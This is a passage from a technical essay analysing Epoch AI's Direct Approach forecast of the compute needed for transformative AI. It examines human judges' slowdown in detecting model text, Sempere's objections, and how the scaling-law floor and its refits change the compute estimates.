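Some data supports Liu's slowdown. In early 2023, more than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports over 10 million conversations in the first month. Players who were talking to a person guessed correctly 73 percent of the time.

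Liu estimates that each side typically wrote 30 to 50 tokens and that players were right in 60 to 70 percent of all games. Accuracy of 60 percent corresponds to odds of 6 to 4, and 70 percent to odds of 7 to 3, so the players had gathered between 0.41 and 0.85 nats of evidence, or roughly 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. For a model with GPT-4's compute, the Chinchilla law gives an ideal judge 0.14 nats per token. Dividing one by the other puts the slowdown between 5 and 14. (Without the rounding, the upper end is 17.)

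This is a very rough measurement. The bots ran on several models, and only GPT-4 has a usable estimate of its training compute. They also played a character in a conversation, while the scaling law describes how well a model continues web text before any further training. Liu's conversion from accuracy to evidence is also too simple, because it assumes every player ends on the same odds. If the evidence is normally distributed across games, an average of only 0.3 nats is enough for 65 percent accuracy, half of what Liu's conversion gives. That would double the slowdown and bring it closer to Epoch AI's median.

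Barnett also estimated the slowdown informally, by asking over what length of text Chinchilla could reason coherently. Someone who thinks it could do so over a tweet but not a short blog post should put the slowdown between 10 and 50. Barnett used this kind of reasoning to reach a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP for transformative AI, with 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound, all with 2022 algorithms. The formula gives nearly the same central range for a 5,600-token paper, from 3 × 10^30 FLOP with a slowdown of 50 to 10^35 FLOP with a slowdown of 10.

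### Sempere's objections to the judge

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) picks out three assumptions in this account of the judge. He calls the overall approach elegant and thinks the assumptions are generally reasonable, but all three bother him.

The constant slowdown irritates him because judges could notice that they were slow, estimate their own factor and correct for it. When a judge with a slowdown of 53 feels 90 percent sure, the text has supplied odds of 9^53 to 1, or about 10^50 to 1. Such a judge would almost never be wrong, and anyone keeping score would soon learn to answer much earlier. In the attention version, a judge who misses 52 tokens out of 53 but handles the rest correctly really is right 90 percent of the time at 90 percent confidence, and can't speed up by being bolder. Barnett and Besiroglu use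 the slowdown version for simplicity because they consider the two fundamentally very similar. Both versions give the same formula, but only the attention version describes someone who would stay slow with practice. It is also what their experiment would measure, since the experiment rewards volunteers for being well calibrated.

Sempere guesses that people also have an error rate, and sometimes take evidence for a model as evidence for a person. Misread evidence cancels out some of the correct evidence, which slows the judge down. It also makes the judge wrong more often than they expect, which the formula doesn't account for.

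Sempere's objection to the stopping rule is that the derivation assumes the judge's confidence rises gradually to the threshold and stops just past it. That would fail for a model whose output is nearly always indistinguishable from a person's but occasionally contains an obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. He doesn't expect the assumption to cause much error.

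That seems right for an ideal judge. A model might imitate people perfectly, except that about once in 170 tokens it writes a garbled word that no person would write. It puts about 0.6 percent of its probability on garbled words, so its gap is 0.0058 nats, which is exactly the central target. By the formula, an ideal judge needs about 400 tokens to detect the model, but the true figure is 170, because the first garbled word gives it away. For a human judge, the formula multiplies the 400 tokens by 53 to get 21,000, but an ordinary reader would also notice the first garbled word at once. For this model to go undetected for 21,000 tokens, its gap would have to be 120 times smaller, which takes more than 10^13 times the compute.

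The true slowdown, s, can also be far above 53. If a model's only fault is that it uses "however" slightly too often, an ideal judge will eventually catch it, but a human reader may never. So s depends on which mistakes remain when the gap is small, and a value measured on today's models may not hold for a model at the target.

The third assumption is ergodicity. Barnett and Besiroglu need it because the tokens in a text depend on each other, so the textbook version of the sequential test, which assumes independent samples, doesn't apply. For a stationary and ergodic source, the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem guarantees that the average surprise over one long text settles at a fixed value, and the drift in the judge's total then settles at the gap. Sempere wonders whether texts that report new scientific discoveries can be ergodic, and whether the assumption should hold over everything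 people will write or everything they could write, since a model's training data doesn't contain all of either.

Liu describes an ergodic speaker as one who never gets stuck in one part of the language, but a scientific paper stays in one part throughout. The drift the judge sees while reading it is therefore the model's gap on scientific papers, which may be larger or smaller than its average gap on the web text used to fit the Chinchilla law. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the law strictly applies only to the models and data it was fitted to.

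### Why the result is a soft upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu note that a program can be excellent at Go without playing like a person. A model might likewise do first-rate research while writing papers that are easy to recognise as its own. If this argument works, writing papers that can't be distinguished from human ones takes more compute than doing good research, and possibly far more. Convergence Analysis adds that AI could also transform society by some route other than automating science.

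Epoch AI calls the bound soft because it is confident in the bound only for given parameter values. The bound would be too low if k were too low or if the scaling law stopped holding within the next ten orders of magnitude. It could also be too high, but Epoch AI expects it to exceed the true requirement by at most a few orders of magnitude as long as models of this general kind remain dominant. Epoch AI's interactive model shifts the distribution downwards to allow for this possible overestimate. Sempere recommends labelling the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold.

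The Direct Approach gives its compute figure only as an amount that should be enough, but the figure is easy to mistake for a requirement. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes a debate in which a sceptic treats it as one. The sceptic says that an AI able to write a scientific paper will need 10^35 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the time, and 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. This is still a strong argument against reaching the target by imitating human text alone.

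Besides s and k, Epoch AI treats four constants of the scaling law as uncertain, giving A and B a standard deviation of 25 and the exponents α and β a standard deviation of 0.05. (It prints the central value of A as 306, where the Chinchilla paper has 406. Using 306 would cut the compute requirement by a little more than half.) The exponents matter far more than A and B. If both exponents are 0.05 lower than the Chinchilla values, reaching the central gap of 0.0058 nats takes 3 × 10^40 FLOP instead of 10^34, and if both are 0.05 higher it takes 2 × 10^29.

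Epoch AI lists no uncertainty for E. The calculation doesn't need one, because s and k set the gap between the target and the floor, and A, B, α and β set the compute needed to bring the reducible loss down to that gap. If those six numbers are held constant, a floor of 1.5 or 1.8 nats gives the same compute requirement as 1.69.

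## Three ways to change the floor and what each does to required compute

If a forecaster raises the assumed floor from 1.69 to 1.8 nats per token, whether the compute requirement rises or falls depends on how they make the change and whether the target is a total loss or a gap above the floor. They could raise E and leave the scaling law's other constants alone, or refit the whole curve so that it still matches the losses DeepMind measured. They could also keep the fitted curve and conclude that the entropy of the text, H, is different from E.

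The table gives an example of each way to change the floor. The figures come from arithmetic on the unrounded Chinchilla law, not from a published forecast. When the target is a gap between the loss and the floor, the examples use the Direct Approach's central value of 0.0058 nats (0.006 rounded), which requires about 10^34 FLOP under that law. The table gives exponents to one decimal place, and an increase of 0.1 multiplies the required compute by about 1.26.

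| Change | Target | What stays fixed | Question it answers | Required compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E rises from 1.69 to 1.78 | Total loss of 1.80 | All other constants of the law | What would the same loss cost on text with a higher floor? | 10^25.9 → 10^30.5 |
| E rises from 1.69 to 1.78 | Gap of 0.0058 | All other constants of the law | What would the same gap cost on text with a higher floor? | 10^34.0, no change |
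| E rises from 1.7 to 1.8, with a refit | Gap of 0.0058 | Loss and slope at 10^21 FLOP | What do the same training runs imply if their losses level off higher up? | 10^34.4 → 10^31.8 |
| H is 0.05 above E | Gap of 0.0058 | The fitted curve | What if the text is less predictable than the fitted floor implies? | 10^34.0 → 10^27.7 |
| H is 0.01 below E | Gap of 0.0058 | The fitted curve | What if the text is more predictable than the fitted floor implies? | 10^34.0 → no finite amount |

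### Raising the floor and nothing else

For a target T set as a total loss, the compute-optimal law gives

C = (K/(T − E))^(1/γ) ≈ (1075/(T − E))^6.46

Take a target of 1.80 and a floor of 1.75. The distance between them is 0.05 nats, 1075 divided by 0.05 is 21,500, and 21,500 raised to the power 6.46 is about 10^28.0. Other floors give these results:

| Assumed floor E | Distance to the target | Required compute (FLOP) | Effect of raising E by another 0.01 |
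|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.200 | 10^24.1 | 1.4 times the compute |
| 1.6934 | 0.107 | 10^25.9 | 1.9 times |
| 1.75 | 0.050 | 10^28.0 | 4.2 times |
| 1.78 | 0.020 | 10^30.5 | 88 times |
| 1.79 | 0.010 | 10^32.5 | target out of reach |

Raising the floor increases the required compute, and each extra hundredth of a nat adds more as the floor approaches the target. Differentiating the formula shows that, for small changes, raising E by 0.01 adds about 0.028/(T − E) orders of magnitude. When the floor is 0.2 nats below the target, an extra hundredth of a nat hardly matters, but at 0.02 nats below, it matters more than any plausible error in the price of hardware.

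Lowering the target by 0.01 has the same effect, since the required compute depends only on the difference T − E. Rounding the floor from 1.6934 to 1.69 lowers the compute required for a target of 1.80 by about a fifth, from 10^25.9 to 10^25.8. For a target of 1.70, the same rounding lowers it by a factor of 15.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the same difficulty for researchers who choose between model designs by extrapolating each design's scaling law. If they extrapolate far enough, the reducible part of the loss almost vanishes, and they are just comparing their estimates of the floor.

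With a gap target, as in the Direct Approach, raising E on its own changes nothing. If g is the permitted gap, the target is T = E + g, and the formula becomes

C = (K/(E + g − E))^(1/γ) = (K/g)^(1/γ)

Raising the floor, E, by 0.1 doesn't change the required compute. It moves the target from a total loss of 1.699 to 1.799, but it also adds 0.1 to every model's predicted loss, so each model is as far from the target as before.

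This insensitivity is only partly reassuring, because the raised curve no longer fits the evidence. Raising the floor to 1.78 adds 0.087 nats to the predicted loss for Chinchilla and every smaller run, taking Chinchilla's from 1.92 to 2.01. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed DeepMind's losses from the colours on a chart and could read each one to within about 0.01 nats. A discrepancy nearly nine times as large, in the same direction for every run, would be obvious.

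Raising E alone makes sense if the text changes. If a developer tests the same models on less predictable writing, and their errors shrink with compute exactly as they did on the old text, then the floor is higher and the rest of the law is the same. In practice, a new source of text would probably change the other constants too.

The same problem affects the exponents, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* varies separately. If both exponents are raised by one standard deviation (0.05) and the other constants keep their Chinchilla values, the law predicts a loss of 1.75 for Chinchilla itself. If both are lowered by the same amount, it predicts 2.57. Neither is close to 1.92. Varying the exponents produces a very wide range of compute requirements, but part of that range comes from curves that existing training runs already rule out. To include only curves that fit those runs,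 a forecaster has to vary the constants together.

### Refitting the curve around a different floor

DeepMind's runs determine well both the loss in the range where it trained models and how fast the loss fell there as compute increased. A refit has to reproduce both. At 10^21 FLOP, which is inside that range, the Chinchilla law gives a loss of about 2.30 nats, falling by about 0.09 nats for each e-fold increase in compute (a factor of 2.72).

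Call the reference compute C₀, the loss there L₀ and the slope m. A power law that passes through this point and levels off at E has the form

L = E + (L₀ − E)·(C/C₀)^(−γ)

Its slope at C₀ is γ(L₀ − E) per e-fold. Setting this equal to m fixes the exponent:

γ = m/(L₀ − E) = 0.09/(2.30 − E)

So the exponent now depends on the floor. The higher the floor, the smaller the reducible loss at 10^21 FLOP, and the larger the share of it that each e-fold of compute must remove to produce the slope that DeepMind observed. Solving for the compute at which the reducible loss equals g gives

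C = C₀·((L₀ − E)/g)^((L₀ − E)/m)

With a floor of 1.7, the reducible loss at 10^21 FLOP is 0.60 nats and γ is 0.15. The reducible loss has to shrink by a factor of 0.60/0.0058, or 103. Compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 103^(1/0.15), or 10^13.4, from 10^21 to 10^34.4 FLOP.

| Assumed floor E | Reducible loss at 10^21 FLOP | γ | Halvings needed to reach 0.0058 | Compute multiplier per halving | Required compute (FLOP) |
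|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.129 | 6.9 | 219 | 10^37.2 |
| 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 6.7 | 102 | 10^34.4 |
| 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.180 | 6.4 | 47 | 10^31.8 |
| 1.9 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 6.1 | 22 | 10^29.2 |

Now a higher floor reduces the compute needed to reach the target by about 2.7 orders of magnitude for every 0.1 nats. Most of the reduction comes from the change in the exponent. Raising the floor from 1.7 to 1.8 barely changes the number of halvings, which stays above six, but the factor by which each one multiplies compute falls by more than half. If the exponent had stayed at 0.15, the smaller starting gap would have reduced compute by only half an order of magnitude.

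These four curves are hard to tell apart at compute levels near those of the training runs. Their losses lie between 2.54 and 2.57 at 10^20 FLOP, and between 2.12 and 2.14 at 10^22 FLOP. But the compute needed to reach the target loss differs by eight orders of magnitude across the curves.

The figures depend somewhat on the reference point. Using the law's more exact values at 10^21 FLOP, a loss of 2.295 and a slope of 0.0932, lowers every requirement in the table by 0.4 to 0.7 orders of magnitude but barely changes the effect of 0.1 nats. Moving the reference point matters more. If the runs determined the loss and slope at 10^23 FLOP instead, changing the floor by 0.1 nats near its fitted value would change required compute by about 4.7 orders of magnitude, because 0.1 nats is a third of the reducible loss there, compared with a sixth at 10^21 FLOP. However, runs that large would also make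 a 0.1-nat error in the floor less likely.

#### Why the sign reverses

The refit reverses the sign only if the target moves with the floor. When the target is a gap of 0.0058 nats, raising the floor from 1.7 to 1.8 raises the total loss at the target from 1.706 to 1.806. The losses of existing models do not change, since the refitted curve still has to pass through them, so the target is 0.1 nats closer to them. In the calculation without a refit, those losses rose by the same amount as the target, so the required compute did not change.

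If the target is a fixed total loss, raising the floor and refitting the curve makes it level off closer to the target, so reaching the target takes more compute. For a total loss of 1.80, the requirement rises from 10^26.2 FLOP with a floor of 1.7 to 10^29.2 with a floor of 1.78. Without the refit, it would rise from 10^26.0 to 10^30.5. The refitted curve's steeper exponent cancels a third of the increase, measured in orders of magnitude, but can never cancel all of it.

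Differentiation shows why. Write a for the reducible loss at the reference point, L₀ − E. For a gap target, the change in ln C for each nat added to E is

−(1 + ln(a/g))/m

This is negative for any gap smaller than a. For a total-loss target, with x for the ratio (L₀ − E)/(T − E), it is

(x − 1 − ln x)/m

This is positive when x is greater than 1, that is, when the target is below the reference loss. Dividing either expression by 2.303 converts it to orders of magnitude. For the gap of 0.0058 and a floor of 1.7, the result is −27 per nat, or −2.7 per 0.1 nats.

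Knowing whether the assumed floor is too high or too low is therefore not enough to predict which way a forecast will move. Two forecasters could both raise their estimate of the floor, refit the same curve to the same data, and move their compute requirements in opposite directions, because one's target is a loss of 1.80 nats and the other's is a model that goes undetected for 21,000 tokens.

#### The same trade-off in real fits

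Researchers who fit scaling laws often find this link between the floor and the exponent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the uncertainty from estimating the floor as "coupled to the amplitude and slope", which here are K and γ. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits one set of runs twice, getting an exponent of 0.044 with no floor and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99.

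*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) provides a more thorough test, comparing two designs for models that take both images and text. It fixes the floor at a series of values, from a twentieth of the best estimate to nearly one and a half times it, and refits the other constants each time. Lowering the floor lowers every exponent. For text that accompanies images, one design's exponent falls from 0.300 at the best-fitting floor of 0.403 to 0.144 at the lowest floor.

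They also extrapolate to the compute at which one design should overtake the other. Moving the floor up or down by 10 percent, or about 0.04, puts this crossing anywhere from 4.8 × 10^21 to 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP. This range spans nearly a factor of two, even though the crossing is less than ten times their largest compute budget. The Direct Approach extrapolates much further, from runs of about 10^21 FLOP to a target near 10^34.

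Dropping the floor altogether does make the fit to the data noticeably worse. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tries this on six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. It cuts the exponent nearly in half and makes the average squared error almost ten times as large. But the paper warns that fitting a line to the reducible loss requires an "extremely accurate estimate of E", particularly at the far end of the curve. An error of 0.01 nats in the floor is less than 2 percent of the reducible loss at 10^21 FLOP, but larger than the entire reducible loss at the Direct Approach's target.

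The Chinchilla law provides a good check on whether a higher floor raises or lowers required compute. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, the floor rose to 1.817 and β rose from 0.285 to 0.366, which raises γ from 0.155 to 0.178. With the refitted constants, a gap of 0.0058 nats requires 10^31.8 FLOP, about 1/170 of what the original constants require. When they included five outlying runs, which had very little training data for their size, the floor rose to 1.89 and the requirement fell to 10^30.5 FLOP.

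On its own, raising the floor by 0.124 nats would lower the required compute by 3.2 orders of magnitude, but the main refit lowers it by only 2.2. At 10^21 FLOP, the refit has a loss of 2.31, compared with 2.30 for the original curve, and a slope of 0.087, compared with 0.093. Together, these small differences account for the remaining order of magnitude, so the slope deserves nearly as much attention as the floor.

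Convergence Analysis ran both sets of constants through a copy of the Direct Approach's Python notebook, and the median requirement also fell, from about 10^36 to about 10^34 FLOP. Both figures are higher than the ones here because the notebook uses different distributions for the slowdown and for k, but the drop is about the same size.

The effect is the opposite for a forecaster with an absolute target. For a total loss of 1.85, switching from the original constants to the refitted ones raises the required compute from 10^24.8 to 10^27.6 FLOP. A total loss of 1.80 becomes unreachable because it is below the new floor.

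#### Two things that soften the effect

Epoch AI treats its compute requirement as an upper bound, so its model moves the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, leaving each value at 5/7 of its original distance in orders of magnitude. A requirement of 10^34 FLOP becomes 10^31.4. Any change in the requirement also shrinks to 5/7 of its size, so changing the floor by 0.1 nats shifts the requirement by about 1.9 orders of magnitude instead of 2.7.

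Changing the floor also has a softer effect if the forecaster measures the slowdown factor instead of guessing it. A measurement like the one Liu made from the chat game depends on the floor because it uses GPT-4's gap under the scaling law. On the refitted curves, that gap is 0.136 nats if the floor is 1.7 but only 0.084 if it is 1.8. The players' results are the same under either floor, but the higher floor means they had less evidence, so they must have been quicker judges than the lower floor implied.

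If the measurement implies a slowdown of 53 at a floor of 1.7, it implies 33 at 1.8. A smaller slowdown means judges are quicker, so the model's loss has to be closer to the floor. The requirement at 1.8 is therefore 10^32.9 FLOP, rather than the 10^31.8 it would be if the slowdown stayed at 53. Raising the floor still lowers the requirement, but by 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 2.7.

There is a neater way to write this version. If a model with compute C_ref lasts k_ref tokens against human judges, and the target is k tokens, then

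C = C_ref·(k/k_ref)^(1/γ)

Neither the gap nor the slowdown appears, so the floor can affect required compute only through the exponent. This would be a better way to make the forecast if someone could measure k_ref properly. It would still assume that the reducible loss is the gap to human text.

### When the text's entropy is not the fitted floor

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that E = H. If the two differ, the actual gap is

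gap = (E − H) + K·C^(−γ)

Compute shrinks only the second term. To bring the gap down to g, the reducible loss has to fall to g + H − E, so

C = (K/(g + H − E))^(1/γ)

This has the same form as the formula for an absolute target, with H + g as the target. Once H is known, H + g is a specific total loss. The fitted curve levels off at E, so it reaches that loss only if H + g is greater than E.

#### Entropy below the floor

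If H is below E by more than 0.0058 nats, g + H − E is negative and no amount of compute can reach the target, because the gap stays above E − H. Required compute rises steeply as H approaches this limit, from 10^36.1 FLOP when H is 0.003 nats below E to 10^39.6 FLOP when it is 0.005 nats below.

The leftover gap puts a ceiling on how long any model that follows the curve can pass as human:

largest possible k = s·ln(10)/(E − H)

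If H is 0.1 nats below E, an ideal judge would identify even an infinitely large model after about 23 tokens. Multiplying by the median slowdown of 53.1 gives a ceiling of about 1,200 tokens. The ceiling is about 2,400 tokens if H is 0.05 nats below E, and 12,200 if it is 0.01 below. At that slowdown, a paper of 5,600 tokens is possible only if the difference is less than 0.022 nats.

Better algorithms wouldn't help if the forecast counts them only as extra effective compute, because no amount of compute brings a model's loss below E. The developer would need an improvement that lowers the curve's floor.

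#### Entropy above the floor

If the entropy of the text, H, is higher than the fitted floor, E, part of the fitted reducible loss is actually randomness, and existing models are closer to human text than they appear. Required compute falls to 10^31.2 FLOP if H is 0.01 nats above E, 10^27.7 if it is 0.05 above, and 10^25.9 if it is 0.1 above.

A forecaster might trust the fitted curve and expect H to equal E, but allow for a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats. There is then a 42 percent chance that no amount of compute is enough, and a 37 percent chance that less than 10^31.2 FLOP is enough. The central estimate of 10^34 FLOP falls between these outcomes, in a range with a probability of about 21 percent. The forecaster can't ignore an error of 0.03 nats in the floor when the target gap measured from it is only 0.0058 nats.

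The low compute requirements for a high H can't be relied on, though. The loss can't fall below H, but the fitted curve keeps falling towards E, so the law must fail before its curve passes below H. If H is 0.1 nats above E, the curve reaches H at 10^26.0 FLOP, which is 1.4 times the compute at which the model reaches the target. If H is 0.05 or 0.01 nats above E, the multiple is 2 or 19, respectively.

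The losses would probably start to flatten well above H rather than follow the law almost all the way down and then stop abruptly. That would leave a larger gap than the formula assumes, so the true requirement would be higher than 10^25.9. A natural correction is to refit the curve so that it levels off at H, which amounts to the earlier calculation, where the floor and the exponent change together.

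| H compared with the fitted floor | Compute if the fitted law holds down to the target (FLOP) | Compute if the curve is refitted to level off at H (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 below | no finite amount | 10^36.7 |
| 0.01 below | no finite amount | 10^34.3 |
| Equal | 10^34.0 | 10^34.0 |
| 0.01 above | 10^31.2 | 10^33.8 |
| 0.05 above | 10^27.7 | 10^32.7 |
| 0.1 above | 10^25.9 | 10^31.4 |

The last column uses more precise values for the loss and slope at 10^21 FLOP so that both methods agree when H equals E. A higher entropy reduces the required compute in both columns, but a 0.1-nat increase reduces it by eight orders of magnitude in one and by less than three in the other.

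For a high H, the refit is the more believable of the two, because the original law has to fail and the refit at least gives a possible curve. The size of its effect is still uncertain, since the refit assumes that losses follow a single power law all the way to H. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* finds that one exponent doesn't describe its runs well, because they improve quickly at small scale, with an exponent of about 0.115, and slowly at large scale, with an exponent of about 0.032.

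If H is low, you can't tell from the arithmetic alone which column applies. DeepMind's estimate of E might be too high, in which case the same kind of model would level off at a lower loss with enough training. The refit then applies, and an entropy 0.1 nats below the fitted floor multiplies the compute needed to reach the target by several hundred. Or the estimate might be right, and models of this kind might have a limit above the entropy of the text. The training runs would look the same in that case, but no amount of compute would reach the target.

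## How precisely training data fix the floor

A forecaster should vary the floor more widely when the training runs determine it less precisely. The runs behind the Chinchilla law leave it uncertain by about a tenth of a nat. Since 2024, three groups have fitted the Chinchilla formula to the same DeepMind chart and found floors between 1.82 and 1.91 nats. That spread is about 15 times the Direct Approach's target gap of 0.0058 nats.

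### Why E is hard to estimate

A training run yields a single loss, which the Chinchilla law treats as the sum of the floor (E), a parameter term and a data term. Fitting the law means estimating how much of the loss belongs to each. Sempere points out that E can seemingly be estimated only through the other constants, which makes it a "dangling parameter". The law has five fitted constants, and E reminds him of the old joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant and a fifth makes it wiggle its trunk.

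*Foundations of the Scaling Law* divides a typical loss curve into three stretches: a plateau where the model has too little data to learn much, a long power-law decline, and a second plateau at the floor. DeepMind's runs lie on the decline. Researchers can measure the loss and its slope there directly, but the floor affects only how quickly the slope flattens. If the loss at some compute level is L₀ and it falls by m for each e-fold increase in compute, the curvature at that point is

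m²/(L₀ − E)

A higher floor makes the curve bend more sharply. At 10^21 FLOP, where the loss is about 2.30 nats and m is about 0.09, the curvature is 0.0135 for a floor of 1.7 and 0.0162 for a floor of 1.8. Even with ten times more or less compute, the two curves are only 0.006 to 0.009 nats apart. That gap is smaller than the error in reading a single loss from DeepMind's chart, so estimating E requires averaging over many runs.

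*Small-Scale Experiments* shows that estimates of the floor from small models can be very unreliable. The study drew several independent samples of 128 training runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each sample. The fits agreed well near the data, but the irreducible error "varies wildly" between samples. The paper concludes that such estimates aren't reliable until the loss visibly begins to level off.

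### The Chinchilla replication

Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett built the Direct Approach on DeepMind's published constants. A year later, they and two colleagues at Epoch AI checked those constants. The DeepMind paper shows its losses as coloured dots on a chart, so the team extracted the dots from the file. Each dot's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs.

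They excluded five of these runs, all of which had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Some of the five had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. They fitted DeepMind's formula to the other 240 runs, using the same measure of error as DeepMind, which gives outliers less weight than squared error does. They then drew 4,000 random samples of 240 runs, with repeats allowed, and refitted the formula to each sample to see how much the constants varied.

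"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" estimates the floor at 1.817 nats, with a standard error of 0.03, while DeepMind estimated 1.693. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The data exponent β also differs significantly, but A, B and α do not.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the original constants. One is the rounding of β, which explains most of the poor fit of the constants printed in the paper. On their data, the log-likelihood (a measure of fit; higher is better) is 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the replication. But rounding barely changes the floor, which is 1.69 either way.

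The other fault, which made the floor wrong, was in the optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the minimum. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake, which also explains why the team's confidence intervals were so narrow. For the exponent that sets how model size should grow with compute, they reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

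Two other methods that DeepMind used to find the best balance between model size and data also support the new constants. Both gave roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. For a model on that scale, the replication also gives about 20, while the original fitted law gives about 70.

#### What the correction does to the requirement

With the replicated constants, the compute needed for a gap g is (2709/g)^5.61 instead of (1075/g)^6.46, so the target gap of 0.0058 nats takes 10^31.8 FLOP instead of 10^34.0. The two floors differ by 0.124 nats, about 20 times the target gap. A model that reaches the target under the original law has a loss of 1.699, which is below the lowest loss possible under the replicated law.

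The two laws still make similar predictions for models of ordinary size. The table compares their predictions for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and adds the fit that Besiroglu and colleagues made with the five outliers included.

| Constants | Floor E | Data exponent β | Data term (nats) | Predicted loss (nats) | Compute for a gap of 0.0058 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
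| DeepMind's, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.285 | 0.302 | 2.355 | 10^34.0 |
| Replication, 240 runs | 1.817 | 0.366 | 0.197 | 2.372 | 10^31.8 |
| Replication, 245 runs | 1.890 | 0.452 | 0.134 | 2.387 | 10^30.5 |

From the top row to the bottom, the floor rises by 0.197 nats but the predicted loss rises by only 0.032. A smaller data term accounts for nearly all of the difference. These rows show the trade-off between floor and exponent in actual fits. A steeper data term is smaller at 100 billion tokens, so the floor has to be higher to match the measured loss.

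Five runs out of 245 can move the floor by 0.07 nats. Those runs used very little data and their losses are among the furthest above the floor, so they contain almost no direct information about it. But matching them requires a steep data term, which leaves more of the loss in every other run to be attributed to the floor. Including these outliers also makes the fit much less certain. The standard error for E is 0.044, and the estimate of B is 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650.

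Even without the outliers, the standard error is 0.03 nats, five times the target gap. If the curve's loss and slope at 10^21 FLOP stay fixed, an error of 0.03 nats in the floor moves the compute requirement by about 0.8 orders of magnitude. A 95 percent interval for the floor then gives a requirement of roughly 10^30.2 to 10^33.4 FLOP, before counting uncertainty in the slope, the slowdown factor or k. That interval also assumes the Chinchilla formula has the right shape.

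### Other formulas, other floors

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* repeats the fit to the 240 points and gets the same floor, 1.8172, but finds that the formula fits relatively poorly. Fitting a separate curve to each model size cuts the average squared error to about a sixth, and the data exponent, which the Chinchilla law treats as a constant, then ranges from about 0.3 to 0.6. Separate curves have many more constants, so some improvement was inevitable. However, a neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D, without assuming any formula, also has about half the formula's error on runs left out of the fit.

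The study uses the neural network to trace the lowest loss for each amount of compute and finds an exponent γ of 0.16, compared with 0.178 from the formula. If the curve keeps the replication's loss and slope at 10^21 FLOP, lowering the exponent this slightly puts the floor at about 1.76 and raises the compute needed to reach the target gap from 10^31.8 to 10^33.3 FLOP.

A larger change comes from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta. The Chinchilla law adds its parameter and data terms, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. The Meta team estimated from several hundred training runs how the two interact and found that this isn't so: scaling both together helps more than the sum suggests. They therefore added one constant, k (unrelated to the k of k-performance):

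L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the Chinchilla law when k equals 1. Fitting k to the data, rather than setting it to 1, gave a value below 1 and a lower floor on every set of runs.

| Training runs | Floor with k = 1 | Floor with k fitted | Fitted k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own runs | 1.75 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| Farseer, a public set of runs | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Farseer, code only | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
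| DeepMind's chart, all 245 runs | 1.91 | 1.85 | 0.77 |

Floors can be compared within a row, where only the formula changes, but not between rows, because the text differs. On Meta's runs, adding one constant to the formula lowers the floor by 0.61 nats. The estimate with k = 1 varied by only 0.02 nats when the team repeated the fit on different subsets of the runs, so the usual error bar doesn't reflect the change from the added constant, which is thirty times as large.

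The exponent k greatly changes the compute needed to reach a gap target. Raising the sum to the power k does not change the best split between parameters and data, so the lowest reducible loss for a given amount of compute is the Chinchilla expression raised to the power k. With the constants Videau and colleagues report for their own runs, reaching a gap of 0.0058 nats takes about 10^33.6 FLOP with k = 1 and about 10^43 with the fitted k.

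The formula with the lower floor also predicted better on three held-out runs of around 10^22 FLOP, with an average error of 0.7 percent, against 5.2 percent for the Chinchilla formula. On DeepMind's data the two were about equally accurate. None of Videau and colleagues' runs reaches the scale where loss levels off, so they think the data determine the total loss but not how it divides between a constant floor and a term that is still shrinking. They therefore do not conclude that the true floor is as low as 1.14, let alone 0.03.

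*A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It finds that the irreducible term and the constant describing the curve's shape are "one degree of freedom, not two", so fitting the curve does not measure the floor. It also derives an upper limit for the irreducible term, but shows that the published training runs don't get close enough to the floor to test this limit at any precision.

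### Equally good fits that diverge

Even with the formula settled, one set of runs can support very different curves. The usual procedure starts an optimizer from a grid of several thousand points and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, asked what other constants would have fitted at least as well. They applied the five-constant Chinchilla formula to four real sets of runs:

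| Training runs | Number of runs | Largest run (FLOP) | 300 times the largest (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's runs on the DCLM web corpus | 149 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Delphi, an open set of runs | 81 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepMind's Chinchilla runs | 123 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 9.0 × 10^23 |
| Meta's Llama 3 runs | 133 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^24 |

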